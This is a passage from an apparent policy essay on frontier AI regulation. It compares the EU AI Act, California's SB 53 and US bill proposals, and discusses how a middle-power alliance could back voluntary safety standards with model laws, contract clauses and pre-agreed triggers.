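| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | General duties that companies can meet by following a code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must follow frameworks they write themselves | No |
| FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan | Proposal | No binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Proposal | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
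| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended harm that models cause to third parties | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028.

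The proposals can affect developers before they become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so p, the chance of a federal law, is probably higher than when the companies signed the White House accord. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Developers also know that a later president could sign a bill that this one will not, which gives them some reason to show that voluntary standards work.

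An American law would reach most frontier developers directly, but an alliance could not control it or rely on Congress to pass it. Congress would also write it mainly to protect Americans, and might give foreign testers and customers no role.

### Does law age too quickly, burden small companies or stop at the border?

The most common objection to binding rules is that AI changes faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The EU therefore puts broad duties in the Act and the details in the code, which the AI Office must review at least every two years. Updating the code is faster than amending a statute but still slow for this technology, given that OpenAI considered its own framework obsolete after less than three years.

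Broad duties stay useful longer than detailed ones, but it is harder for companies to know what broad duties require, as the dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during testing shows. A legislature can reduce this problem by keeping the basic duty the same and letting a regulator update thresholds and test methods.

The concern about small companies is easier to answer for safety rules than for other rules. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold excludes nearly every start-up, and the EU's safety chapter applies to very few providers. But the EU's basic rules on documentation and copyright cover much smaller companies, and the maximum fine is larger relative to their sales. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined €15 million, which is 30% of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to fine a small company that much, but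 a lower maximum would be more reassuring.

Enforcement abroad is the hardest problem for middle powers. A regulator in Brussels or Seoul cannot search an office in San Francisco. It can require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, fine its local subsidiary, or restrict its sales. These measures depend on the developer wanting to stay in the market, and they do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

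The size of the market also limits how large a fine can usefully be. By the earlier estimates, the EU supplies about 5% of Anthropic's revenue, so a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal roughly seven months of European sales. A company might pay that once and change its conduct, but it would probably leave the market if it expected to pay every year. A larger group of countries with similar laws could impose heavier penalties before leaving became cheaper than staying.

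The doubts about a small group's legitimacy apply to binding rules too. Ryan adds that a closed coalition of democracies could not detect risks outside its member countries, and proposes giving the countries most exposed to those risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. This argument is weaker against a group that sets conditions only for its own market. Even so, an alliance would learn more about incidents if countries outside it could submit reports and help choose what to test.

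### How could an alliance supply a backstop?

A middle-power alliance would have no parliament, so it could not pass a law for all its members. The members could instead write agreed rules into their own laws, as Basel Committee members do. They could also act through government contracts or agree in advance how to respond to a breach.

#### Matching national laws

Members could agree on a model law and each pass it separately. The simplest version would require a developer selling in the country to keep any commitment it has made under the alliance's standard. This would copy California's idea, except that the alliance would write the commitments. Legislators would not have to settle every technical question, and the alliance could update the standard without twelve new votes. But parliaments may object to giving legal force to a text they do not control, and developers that never signed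 would have no new duties.

A stronger version would require every frontier developer to pass certain tests, but it would take much longer to enact. Half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding AI law of their own, though two of these, France and Germany, are covered by the EU's. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps in their domestic rules before governments agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. A duty to report serious incidents would be a good place to start, because they found no jurisdiction outside the EU that requires this of model providers.

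The prospect of uncoordinated laws also gives an alliance something to bargain with. Brookings reports that Amodei urged governments at the G7 summit to "resist the temptation to splinter". Suppose twelve different laws would cost a developer $50 million each, while one common standard would cost $300 million. Replacing the laws with the standard would save the developer $300 million. However, the developer will pay for the standard only if it believes that most of the twelve governments would otherwise legislate, and few have done so.

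#### Clauses in contracts

Each government could put the same clause in its contracts for AI services. The supplier would guarantee that the model had passed named tests, agree to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and accept the same tests again after a major update. If the supplier broke these terms, the government could suspend the service, recover part of the price or end the contract, and the ordinary courts could enforce the clause.

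The clause needs graduated penalties. If the only remedy were to end the contract, a health ministry that relied on the model would never do so. A deduction of 10% from each month's payment until the developer fixed the problem would do less harm to both sides, and officials would be more likely to apply it.

Financial regulators could extend the same terms to private buyers by telling banks to include the clause in their contracts. Schwab and colleagues judged 15 of the 21 provisions in financial regulators' guidance enforceable in practice, but none of the few sectoral provisions aimed at evaluating the developer's own model. The clause would let each bank enforce the terms against its supplier.

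#### An agreed trigger

Governments could also decide in advance what they will do if voluntary action fails. A useful plan would specify an event that outsiders can verify, a deadline, who decides whether the event has happened, and an action each government can take by itself. For example, members could agree that if any leading developer releases a frontier model without an outside test after 1 January 2028, they will, within 90 days, stop signing new contracts with that developer.

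A trigger is useful because it raises q, the chance that members will act. In the earlier example, twelve members that each supply 1.2% of a developer's profit put $1.44 billion at stake. If the developer sees a 10% chance that they will shut it out, its expected loss is $144 million, so it will ignore a standard that costs $300 million to meet. If an agreed trigger raises that chance to 30%, the expected loss is $432 million, and complying becomes cheaper. Stopping only new government contracts would put much less at stake, so a trigger for an expensive standard would have to cover private purchases too.

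Members will be tempted to back out when the trigger event happens, especially if the United States objects. One protection is to make action the default, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany restored the sanctions this way in 2025. An alliance could suspend new contracts automatically unless two-thirds of its members voted against the suspension.

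No government can guarantee that its parliament will pass a bill, so the automatic steps should be ones that ministers and regulators can already take, such as changing tender conditions or issuing guidance to banks. Governments could also promise to introduce legislation if the developer still refused after a year. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that the alliance should also pay for regular inspections from the start, because developers that sign only to avoid these steps will be the least likely to follow through.
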